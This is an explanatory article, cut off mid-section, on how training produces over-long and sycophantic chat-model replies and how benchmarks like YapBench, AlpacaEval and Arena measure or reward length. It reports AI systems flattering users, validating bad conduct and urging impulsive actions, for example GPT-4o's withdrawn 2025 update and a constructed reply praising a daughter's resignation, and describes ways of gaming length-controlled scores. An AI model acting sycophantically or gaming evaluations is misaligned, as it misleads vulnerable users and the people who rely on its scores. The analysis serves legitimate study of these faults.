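# Over-long and sycophantic replies from chat models, and their effect on distressed users

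## How chat models are trained, and what makes a reply too long or sycophantic

A chat model is a language model trained further to answer users' messages as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them for code, translation, and personal advice and support, which *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes as the most frequent use.

People often complain that chat models write long replies, often with headings and bullet points, and tend to agree with the user. Both tendencies come largely from how developers train the models. Usually they waste a minute of the reader's time or make a reply slightly less accurate. They may do more harm to someone in distress, though researchers have measured only some of that harm and inferred the rest.

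### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network processes an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues text but has no settled habit of answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the fact that 2009 started on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the same family, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped. So further training can shorten an answer as well as lengthen it.

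The next step is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example answers to instructions and train the model to imitate them, using the same next-token method as before. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established this approach with OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers for some 13,000 prompts. Training sets have since grown to around a million examples, and other language models now write most of them.

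Writing a good answer takes more work than choosing between finished ones, so developers next have the model produce several answers to one prompt and ask a rater which is best. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one the rater preferred. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gave between six and 36 pairs per ranking. Their instructions for labelling the training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the labels reflect a fair amount of individual taste.

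People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers use pairs of answers, each with the preferred one marked, to train a reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts it until the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher (the Bradley-Terry formula relates the gap between two scores to the probability of a preference). The next stage of training uses only this score, which can be raised by any feature that was more common in preferred answers, including length and bold headings.

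The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chat model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage. Engineers call the chat model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. They also penalise it for moving too far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising hard for its scores produces answers that score well but aren't good.

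Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the chat model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. With either method, the chat model learns the raters' preferences.

By 2026 the leading training recipes have many more stages. Developers repeat the rounds of training and add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. Some labs train about ten specialist models and distil them into one. Language models increasingly replace the human raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT with a mixture of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them.

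Lambert argues that the preference stage still mostly shapes style. The book prints two answers from Tülu 3 70B to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", one after instruction tuning only and one after DPO as well. The first is four paragraphs of prose. The second has two opening paragraphs, a numbered list of five points with bold labels, a bulleted list of four applications, a numbered list of four challenges and a closing paragraph, although the developers had used a version of DPO that corrects for length. The information in the two answers is similar. One pair of answers is weak evidence, but Lambert presents it as typical.

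### Length and format

A reply is too long when it has more text than the reader needs, so no fixed word limit applies to every reply. A tenant who wants a lease explained clause by clause may need two thousand words, but sixty are too many for someone asking whether to put water on a burning pan. Developers have known about the problem from the start. Ouyang and colleagues told the raters in their final evaluation that helpfulness includes "not giving overly long or rambling answers", but they still listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults.

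Length bias is the tendency of a rater, a reward model or an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) to score longer answers higher when the content is equal. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) defines it this way for LLM judges and warns that training on their judgments can produce overly long responses.

Changing a reply's length without changing its content is harder than it looks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates length bias with a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise and a 41-word version. But the longer version also mentions thirty minutes of exercise a day and the stress hormone cortisol, so a rater who chose it may just have liked the extra facts.

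Format bias is the same tendency applied to lists, headings, bold type or emojis. It can occur even when length barely changes. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues give three benefits of exercise once as an eleven-word sentence and once as a twelve-word numbered list. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) argued that researchers had studied verbosity but neglected most other patterns of this kind.

### Agreeing with a claim, agreeing with a person

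Sycophancy means affirming a user's stated or implied view, or the user's self-image, when sound judgement would not. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives nearly the same definition for views, and counts a view as implied if the wording of a question reveals it, as in "Why do all these so-called experts lie about the climate?"

Factual sycophancy is agreement with a false claim. For example, a user writes that Nice is the capital of France, and the model agrees. Testers can catch this easily because they can look up the answer.

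Social sycophancy is the validation of a person's conduct or self-image. Cheng and colleagues open with a post from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. OpenAI's GPT-4o took the poster's side and called the intention to clean up commendable. A human reply said the poster was in the wrong, because visitors to a park without bins are expected to carry their rubbish home. No fact is in dispute, so a fact-checker would pass both answers. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) likewise distinguishes the distortion of facts from pressure to protect a person's desired image. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) treats sycophancy as affirmation of the user's actions, perspectives and self-image.

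Cheng and colleagues take their theory from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used "face" for the self-image a person tries to maintain around others. People want approval (positive face), and they want others not to impose on them (negative face). Praise gives them approval, while hedging, vague suggestions and silence about a bad premise avoid imposing on them. A reply can therefore be sycophantic without flattery.

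*SyPS* (2026) offers a usable distinction between kindness and sycophancy. It says an assistant should adapt its tone to the user's emotional state, but its core judgement should change little in response to cues that press it to protect the user's self-image. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards users' well-being, makes the same distinction when it blames preference labels that reward affirmation for teaching models to confuse empathic support with endorsement. By that standard, "I'm sorry, that sounds frightening" is not sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues, however, count reassurance and empathy without critique as one of their five sycophantic behaviours, which would make ordinary condolence a fault even when someone has just had terrible news. The narrower standard fits such cases better. Because these definitions differ, a percentage for "social sycophancy" is hard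 to interpret without knowing what the testers counted. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also says that the field still lacked a properly validated measure for cases with no ground truth.

### Distressed users and vulnerable users

A distressed user is under acute emotional strain while writing. A vulnerable user is more likely to be harmed by a reply because of their condition or circumstances, whether or not they are distressed at the time. The two groups overlap a good deal.

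Distress is temporary and often shows in a person's message. It also affects how well they can use a reply. In their summary of the psychology, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026, *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*) say that acute stress narrows attention and reduces the working memory available for new information. This is why crisis practice puts listening and steadying the person before information and problem-solving.

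Users can be vulnerable for years without showing it in their messages. Fonseca and colleagues cite a finding that roughly 60% of people who care for a spouse with dementia develop a clinically significant depressive or anxiety disorder within two years. A husband who calmly asks about pill boxes eight months after his spouse's diagnosis is vulnerable, though his question doesn't show it. Someone in the elated phase of a manic episode is also vulnerable, despite feeling wonderful. By contrast, a healthy student panicking over tomorrow's presentation is distressed but will probably be fine by the weekend.

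One would expect excess length to harm distressed users most, because they can take in little, and sycophancy to harm vulnerable users most, because a bad decision or belief does them more damage. This expectation follows from the definitions, and measured effects may not split so clearly between the two groups.

### A constructed example

The message and both replies here are invented. A woman writes in the evening that the doctors told her today that her mother has dementia, and that she is handing in her notice tomorrow so that she can move in with her. A typical long reply goes like this, in outline:

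| Part of the long reply | Length | Format | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry to hear this. Giving up work to be with your mum is a beautiful act of love, and she is lucky to have you." | Little | None | Praise for the plan, and for her, before any question about either |
| Six lists of five points each: understanding the diagnosis; medical next steps; legal and financial planning; a safe home; moving in together; looking after yourself | Nearly all of it: thirty points, few of any use tonight | Headings, bullets, bold labels | The fifth heading presupposes the move |
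| An offer to draft the resignation letter, a care plan or questions for the neurologist | Three more things to consider | Often one more list | The letter would help along a decision that nobody has examined |

The short reply has two sentences: "I'm so sorry, that is a great deal to hear in one day. Before you decide anything about work, what did the doctors tell you?"

Both replies open with sympathy, which isn't a problem in either. The structure of the long one is probably familiar. Cheng and colleagues print a GPT-4o answer to someone who felt that everything their partner said was a lie. It begins with "I'm sorry to hear" and moves straight to numbered steps with bold labels, the first on open communication and the second on professional help. Fonseca and colleagues used simulated caregivers to test four chat models on nearly the same dementia scenario, and all four were wordy.

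The long reply has some merits. All thirty points may be sound, and the daughter may want most of them by next week. Some people calm themselves by planning and would find the question a delay. The short reply also gives her very little if she never writes back.

Still, the model has almost no information about her, and asking one question is an easy way to find out which of the thirty points matter. The resignation is also the one step in her message that she may be unable to undo, yet the long reply praises it and includes a draft letter.

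### Why researchers study the two habits together

Suppose a paid rater has to choose between those two replies. The long one looks complete and warm. The short one looks as if it hardly tried, and its merit lies in what the daughter would say next, which a rater comparing single replies doesn't see. Lambert similarly attributes the growth in length to quick judgments, in which longer answers can feel more thorough, helpful or even trustworthy. The praise also carries no risk for the rater, since someone else's job is at stake. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their labelers had not written the prompts, so they could read a request differently from how the user meant it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examine length, list structure and sycophancy together, as biases that reward models may pick up from the same preference data.

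Replacing paid raters with real users does not solve this problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users in a small test seemed to like the update, but OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the full release because it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, probably including the use of clicks. The users who clicked had written their own prompts, but they judged each reply as they read it, before they had done anything with it.

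Length and sycophancy are separate faults, even though they have a common origin. "Yes, resign" is short and sycophantic, while a very long reply can contradict the user throughout. Fixing one fault also doesn't fix the other. If the long reply to the daughter were cut down to its opening lines, it would still praise her for giving up her job.

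## How excess length is measured, and how tests and leaderboards reward it

Length is easier to measure than sycophancy because a program can count characters, but judging how many of them the reader needed is harder. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that difficulty by testing models only on messages that have a very short ideal answer.

### YapBench

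YapBench is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models) with 304 English prompts. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. The other 60 give the model almost nothing to work with, such as a row of dots, an emoji, the number 42, or a message like "help" or "it doesn't work". For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. For "help", it would be something like "What do you need help with?"

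A reply's YapScore is the number of characters by which it exceeds that answer:

$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the reply and $B$ the length of the minimal answer. The freezing point of water in Celsius needs one character, 0. A reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about impurities and pressure runs to 147 characters, so its YapScore is 146. Markdown symbols and hidden reasoning don't count. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median YapScores in the three groups of prompts, so a few enormous replies can't dominate it.

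GPT-3.5 Turbo, listed as a 2023 model, did best of the 76 models tested, with a YapIndex of 22.7. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did worst with 1,427, or very roughly 240 unneeded words per reply.

| Model | Vague or empty messages | Single facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
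| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Excess length varies with the type of prompt, which the overall score doesn't show. GPT-5 was the most concise of all 76 models on single facts, yet it added a median of 272.5 characters when the message was vague. GPT-4o kept its replies to vague messages short but put a lot of explanation around one-line commands. The later of Z.ai's two GLM models came fourth, which suggests that developers can fix the problem if they want to.

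Some of the replies are funny, such as Gemini 3 Flash's reply to the prompt "42", which mentioned the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow, Jackie Robinson's shirt and the spider that bites Miles Morales. Padding can also introduce mistakes. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, then added that Pluto has a larger diameter, although the diameters it gave show that Pluto is about half as wide as Mercury.

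YapBench has a narrow scope. The researchers sent single messages through a programming interface with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), so the same models may behave differently inside ChatGPT or another product. They settled the minimal answers by internal review, and rewrote or discarded prompts on which they kept disagreeing. That is sensible for questions about capital cities and shell commands, but it leaves out most of the messages where length could do harm. For example, nobody could write an agreed minimal answer to the woman whose mother has dementia. The closest prompts in the benchmark are vague pleas for help, and several otherwise terse models did badly on those.

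### Are replies getting longer?

In YapBench, newer models tended to be slightly wordier. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in YapIndex.

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that mean output length was growing about 2.2 times a year for ordinary models and about 5 times a year for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports these estimates.

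The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI measured something different. Its newsletter describes a trend in "LLM responses to benchmark questions", and the benchmarks were hard exams: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and two sets of competition mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 (June 2023) used an average of 216 tokens and got 31% right, while GPT-4.1 (April 2025) used 797 and got 67% right. That increase is probably not all excess, since writing out the steps is one way models get such questions right.

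For reasoning models, the token counts also include text that users may never see. On the same questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 591 tokens in its ordinary mode and 13,013 with extended reasoning, and its score rose from 66% to 77%. Nearly all of the extra tokens must be reasoning rather than answer. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* points out that developers usually bill for both together, while most recent closed models hide the raw reasoning. Epoch AI's figures are therefore good evidence of what models cost to run, but weak evidence of how much a person has to read after asking an everyday question.

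Some of the growth in length looks wasteful even on tests. Leavitt and colleagues at the data-curation company DatologyAI compared small models that answer questions about images. A model they trained on concise, correct data averaged about 30 tokens per response across 20 tests. Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size, averaged 1,284 tokens and was about one percentage point more accurate. DatologyAI has an interest in this result, and many of the tests call for very short answers, but these caveats probably don't fully account for a fortyfold difference in length with only a one-point difference in accuracy.

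### The win rate on AlpacaEval

Short answers may often be enough, but developers kept releasing wordy models, partly because some of the tests they used to compare models in 2023 and 2024 gave higher scores to longer answers.

AlpacaEval was among the most popular tests of chat models. It has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early public chat model. The tested model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. An LLM judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. A model identical to the baseline would get 50%.

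AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because the people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of length by changing the prompts without changing the models. Adding "Answer with as much detail as possible" raised the baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise while keeping all the necessary information lowered the rate to 22.9%. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, which would have put it above GPT-4 on the March 2024 leaderboard.

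Longer answers may well have been better on average when the benchmark was new. But once developers train models to score well on it, they can make answers longer without making them better, and the correlation between length and quality weakens.

### Taking length out of the score

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

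$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) \;+\; (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is how much stronger the tested model $m$ generally is than the baseline $b$. The last term allows for instruction $x$ being harder for one model than the other.

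The middle term accounts for length. It divides the difference in length between the two answers by $s$, the typical spread of such differences. The tanh function then flattens the result, so a tenth extra paragraph counts for much less than the first. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is how strongly length affects the judge's choice for this pair of models.

After fitting all the terms, the researchers delete the middle one, which is the same as setting the two lengths equal, and average the resulting probabilities. The result still behaves like a win rate, because the baseline gets 50% against itself and swapping two models swaps their scores.

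| Model | Asked to be concise: raw win rate / length-controlled | No request: raw / length-controlled | Asked for detail: raw / length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |

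GPT-4 Turbo kept 1.6 of the 14.3 points it had gained by going into detail. On the leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A version of Mistral that Snorkel AI had trained with DPO, whose answers were over a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell eight. Open models that had gone through preference training lost the most, and Dubois and colleagues think their developers may have exploited the bias.

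As a check, they compared the length-corrected scores with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with so few models the improvement falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). The better match suggests that the LLM judge favored long answers more than people did. But Arena's voters also compared answers of different lengths, and their votes weren't corrected for it, so they may also have favored long answers.

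The correction can also be gamed. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave its good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high score at equal length. In a test with GPT-4's answers, this turned a raw win rate of 3.7% into a corrected rate of 25.9%. A penalty that keeps $\phi$ small reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

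Length still affected scores even without such tricks. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of a model based on Llama 3 8B could range from 23% to 29% when only its target length changed. In the table above, Claude 2.1 still lost seven points when it had to be concise. Some of that drop could be leftover length bias, or its concise answers may really have been worse.

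### Style control on Chatbot Arena

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site that ranks models by people's votes instead of an LLM judge's verdicts. Anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models, but here they score each model rather than each answer. A model's score is called its strength, $\beta$.

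By August 2024 the operators, a research group called LMSYS, had some explaining to do. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, and Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) offered style as the answer to both puzzles. The method resembles the one for AlpacaEval, with style terms inside the ranking formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot (\text{style}_A - \text{style}_B)\big)$$

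Style here means an answer's length and its amount of Markdown (headings, bold type and list items). The coefficients $\gamma$ account for the part of the voting associated with those features. When the operators ranked the models by the strengths that remained, the order changed.

Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later added the number of emojis and five grades of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. They warn that the analysis is observational, so positive answers could tend to be better for other reasons. Length has the same problem. If a thorough model's answers are longer because they contain more information, the length coefficient will include some of the effect of that information.

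In April 2025, users questioned the high ranking of Meta's Llama 4 on the leaderboard, whose operators were by then called LMArena. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the version on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released the results of more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the version that the public could download, and changed its policies. This is good evidence that a large developer tuned a model to please voters, but it doesn't establish how much of the model's appeal came from the length of its replies.

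Correcting for style has since become fairly common. The site, now called Arena, still maintained a style-controlled text ranking in 2026. When a user, andreferretti, pointed out that the public copy lacked a recent Gemini model, the staff added it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length, Markdown and loading time. Some newer rankings avoid the problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a score for models that operate a computer, which is based on how often their commands fail and so can't be improved by a long explanation.

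These corrections remove a reward for excess length but don't penalise it. If two models both write 600 words where 50 would do, neither is marked down for the extra length in a length-controlled comparison. Developers may also keep training on uncorrected preference data.

### When the longer answer is better

So far this treats a preference for length as a mistake, which is only partly fair. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly respond to what the extra words contain. They split the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

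$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and toxicity, not on length. $H$ is information mass, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the instruction. Longer answers usually have more information mass, but repeating a paragraph adds none.

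Their experiments used GPT-4 Turbo as both writer and judge. Length alone did not make an answer win. When they pasted the same answer three times over, it lost to the single copy. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, even though the researchers kept the information mass close to that of normal answers. When the prompt asked only for a comprehensive answer, the result beat the normal answer, which beat a concise one. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.16%.

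This counts in favour of long answers. A judge can reasonably prefer an explanation with two more relevant facts, and a correction that removes all credit for length goes too far. But the account is less useful for deciding which facts are relevant. Desirability is defined by the judge's own acceptance, so when a padded answer loses, one can always conclude that its desirability was low. The prompt that did so well also asked for three things at once, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from information.

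More importantly, information can be new, true and still unwanted. Someone who asks for the largest planet gains information from learning that 1,300 Earths would fit inside Jupiter, but they asked for a name. Hu and colleagues print a case of their own in which the instruction was to decide whether a tweet is offensive. The GPT-4 judge preferred an answer of about 600 words, while people preferred one of about 200. (A "yes" or "no" would arguably have done.)

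Their remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. In the tweet example, the judge then agreed with the people, but only because the 600-word answer was compared with another of about the same length.

Extra information also gives a model more chances to be wrong. In tests by Leavitt and colleagues, a small reasoning model that wrote at length about images named more of the expected objects than their concise model did, by 13 percentage points. But its precision, the share of what it mentioned that the reference descriptions supported, was 10 points lower. Judges don't reliably notice this trade-off. In *Style Over Substance (2025)*, evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short.

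*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many questions have no well-defined right length, so a fair test should state a limit in the instruction. That works well for a test and for a user who knows what they want, but someone who has just had bad news is unlikely to think of adding a word limit.

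## What example answers teach a model about length and layout

When a user sets no word limit, a chat model writes to a default length. Much of that default comes from the example answers used in instruction tuning.

### Learning when to stop

During this stage the model predicts each example answer one token at a time, given the user's message and the real answer up to that point. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, define the quantity that training reduces, called the loss. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, it is

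$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j \in A} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$ in the conversation, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives that token based on all the tokens before it. The sum covers only $A$, the positions in the answers, so the user's words don't count. A token that the model gave a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave 10% adds about 2.3.

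The formula applies to content and presentation alike. "Certainly!", the hash sign that starts a heading and the dash that starts a list item are all made of tokens, so the model learns where they usually appear in the same way it learns which city follows "the capital of France is". The formula also sums over tokens, so as written, a 350-token answer counts about ten times as much as a 35-token one.

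Developers put a special end marker after each example answer. While writing a reply, the model gives this marker a probability at every step, and the software stops the reply when the marker comes up. If a model has a one in four chance of stopping after each sentence, its replies will average four sentences. If longer examples lower the chance to one in eight, the average will rise to eight. In practice the chance depends on the text so far, so layout affects length. After "Here are five tips", for example, the marker is very unlikely until the fifth tip.

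Sometimes a model doesn't learn when to stop. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small models from Mistral AI, reports that ordinary supervised tuning made the smallest reasoning model "overly verbose", with a lot of repetition and replies that never ended. Its developers reduced the problem through distillation, in which the small model learned to match the probabilities that a larger model gave to every possible next token. An example answer shows only one place to stop, so the larger model's probabilities may have helped by also showing where else stopping would have been reasonable.

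### Experiments with longer examples

The best-known experiments on the length of examples date from 2023 and 2024. The models they used are long obsolete, but developers still train models with the same basic objective.

Wang and colleagues trained copies of one model, Meta's LLaMA 13B, on 12 public datasets, one dataset per copy. GPT-4 then compared each copy's replies to the AlpacaEval instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003. Six of the datasets show the pattern:

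| Training data | Source of the answers | Mean answer length (tokens) | Win rate (%) | Score on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | Older language-processing datasets | 31.2 | 3.2 | 50.6 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 64.6 | 21.9 | 45.0 |
| Dolly | People | 91.3 | 13.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| Open Assistant 1 | People | 212.5 | 58.1 | 43.3 |
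| ShareGPT | Various chat models | 357.8 | 70.5 | 49.3 |

The win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a model's replies. Of the 12 datasets, Flan V2 gave the best MMLU score and the worst win rate.

These datasets differ in much more than length, so the correlation doesn't show that length caused the wins. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca make a closer comparison because they use the same 52,002 instructions. GPT-4's answers were two and a half times as long, and training on them nearly tripled the win rate, while the MMLU score rose by less than two points. Some of the gain was probably real, since the school mathematics score also rose, from 9.5% to 16.5%. But GPT-4 was also the judge and may have favoured replies that resembled its own.

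People didn't always agree with that judge. A 7B model trained partly on GPT-written answers had a win rate of 48.6%, against 43.4% for a 65B model trained only on human-written data. But when Wang and colleagues asked researchers and students whether each reply was acceptable on its own, the larger model did better.

To test length more directly, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024, *Long Is More for Alignment*) trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, whatever their quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo had given most of these answers a middling 3.5 out of 5. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3% against a model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had selected or written by hand. People told to ignore length preferred the long-answer model to one trained on all 52,000 Alpaca answers in 71% of 425 comparisons.

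Zhao and colleagues have some good evidence that length bias doesn't explain all this. They blocked the end marker in two rival models until each reply had reached 150 tokens, which made the replies about as long as those of the model trained on long answers. The rivals still lost, which suggests that forcing a model to keep writing doesn't add useful content.

Reply length also doesn't rise in simple proportion to the length of the examples. LIMA's answers were more than twice as long as the 1,000 from Alpaca, yet the models trained on them wrote replies of similar length. Trained on the same 1,000 examples, Llama 2 7B wrote replies averaging 1,810 characters, while Mistral 7B's averaged 937.

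Longer examples may make it harder for a model to learn to end its replies. When the researchers doubled the cap on reply length from 2,048 tokens to 4,096, their best Llama 2 7B model's average reply grew from 1,801 characters to 2,478, with no gain in win rate. A 2,048-token reply is far longer than 1,801 characters, so the most likely explanation is that a minority of replies ran on until the cap cut them off.

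Models can also learn layout from example answers, and a brief suggestion in one prompt can change the layout of a whole training set. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve the 1,000 long answers, with a prompt that suggested changing the level of detail or adding bullet points. Training on the rewritten answers raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 3.2% to 6.0%, while the replies became slightly shorter. The rewriting may also have fixed mistakes, so it is unclear how much the bullet points contributed.

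### Training on concise examples

Developers can also use examples to make replies shorter. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* includes a better-controlled test than its comparison with a much wordier outside model, described earlier. DatologyAI trained pairs of models that answer questions about images. The models in each pair had the same starting model and training recipe, but one learned from a standard public dataset and the other from a version the company had curated for concise, correct answers.

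| Model size | Mean reply, standard data (tokens) | Mean reply, curated data (tokens) | Accuracy, standard data | Accuracy, curated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57.3 | 32.4 | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| 2B | 55.8 | 42.1 | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| 4B | 59.6 | 32.5 | 54.9% | 69.1% |

At equal reply length, the models trained on curated data still answered correctly about 17.6 percentage points more often than those trained on standard data, so the gain wasn't just due to short answers being easier to mark. The models trained on standard data wrote more but were less accurate on all eight kinds of task at both sizes examined (2B and 4B).

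This is good evidence that training data can make a model brief without making it worse. It is weaker evidence that brevity itself improved the answers, because curation also changed their correctness. The tests were mostly questions with a short right answer, and nobody in the study asked the models for advice.

### Where the examples come from

The people who wrote the example answers for InstructGPT kept them short. Ouyang and colleagues report that answers to prompts written by contractors averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer. Answers to customers' prompts averaged 88. Many of the contractors' prompts gave several solved cases of a task and asked for one more, which calls for a short answer. The warning against rambling was for raters, so it doesn't explain why the writers were brief.

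Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset for training reward models, raters mark irrelevant information and count repetition against an answer's clarity. They also rate verbosity on a scale where a verbose answer is "long winded and/or detailed", so a high rating could mean either padding or useful detail.

Language models now write most of the examples, so a new model picks up the habits of the old one. Wang and colleagues discuss an argument by Gudibande and others that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but did not gain its knowledge. Wang and colleagues' own results were more favourable, with real gains in ability when the data covered a wide range of skills. Style transferred easily in both cases. Distillation may transfer it even more directly, since the new model learns how likely the old one was, at each point, to start a list or stop. *Ministral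 3* also used this method for its ordinary chat models, with the larger Mistral Medium 3 as the teacher.

A model may even exaggerate a habit it learns from example answers. GPT-4 produced toxic text 10.6% of the time on a test designed to provoke it, while LLaMA 13B trained on GPT-4's answers did so only 1.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models had overlearned the style of refusing. This exaggeration looks harmless, but the same could happen with lists or closing offers of help. A model can also hardly learn a habit its examples lack, such as giving very brief replies, which are nearly absent from synthetic counselling data.

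### Padding when the model is unsure

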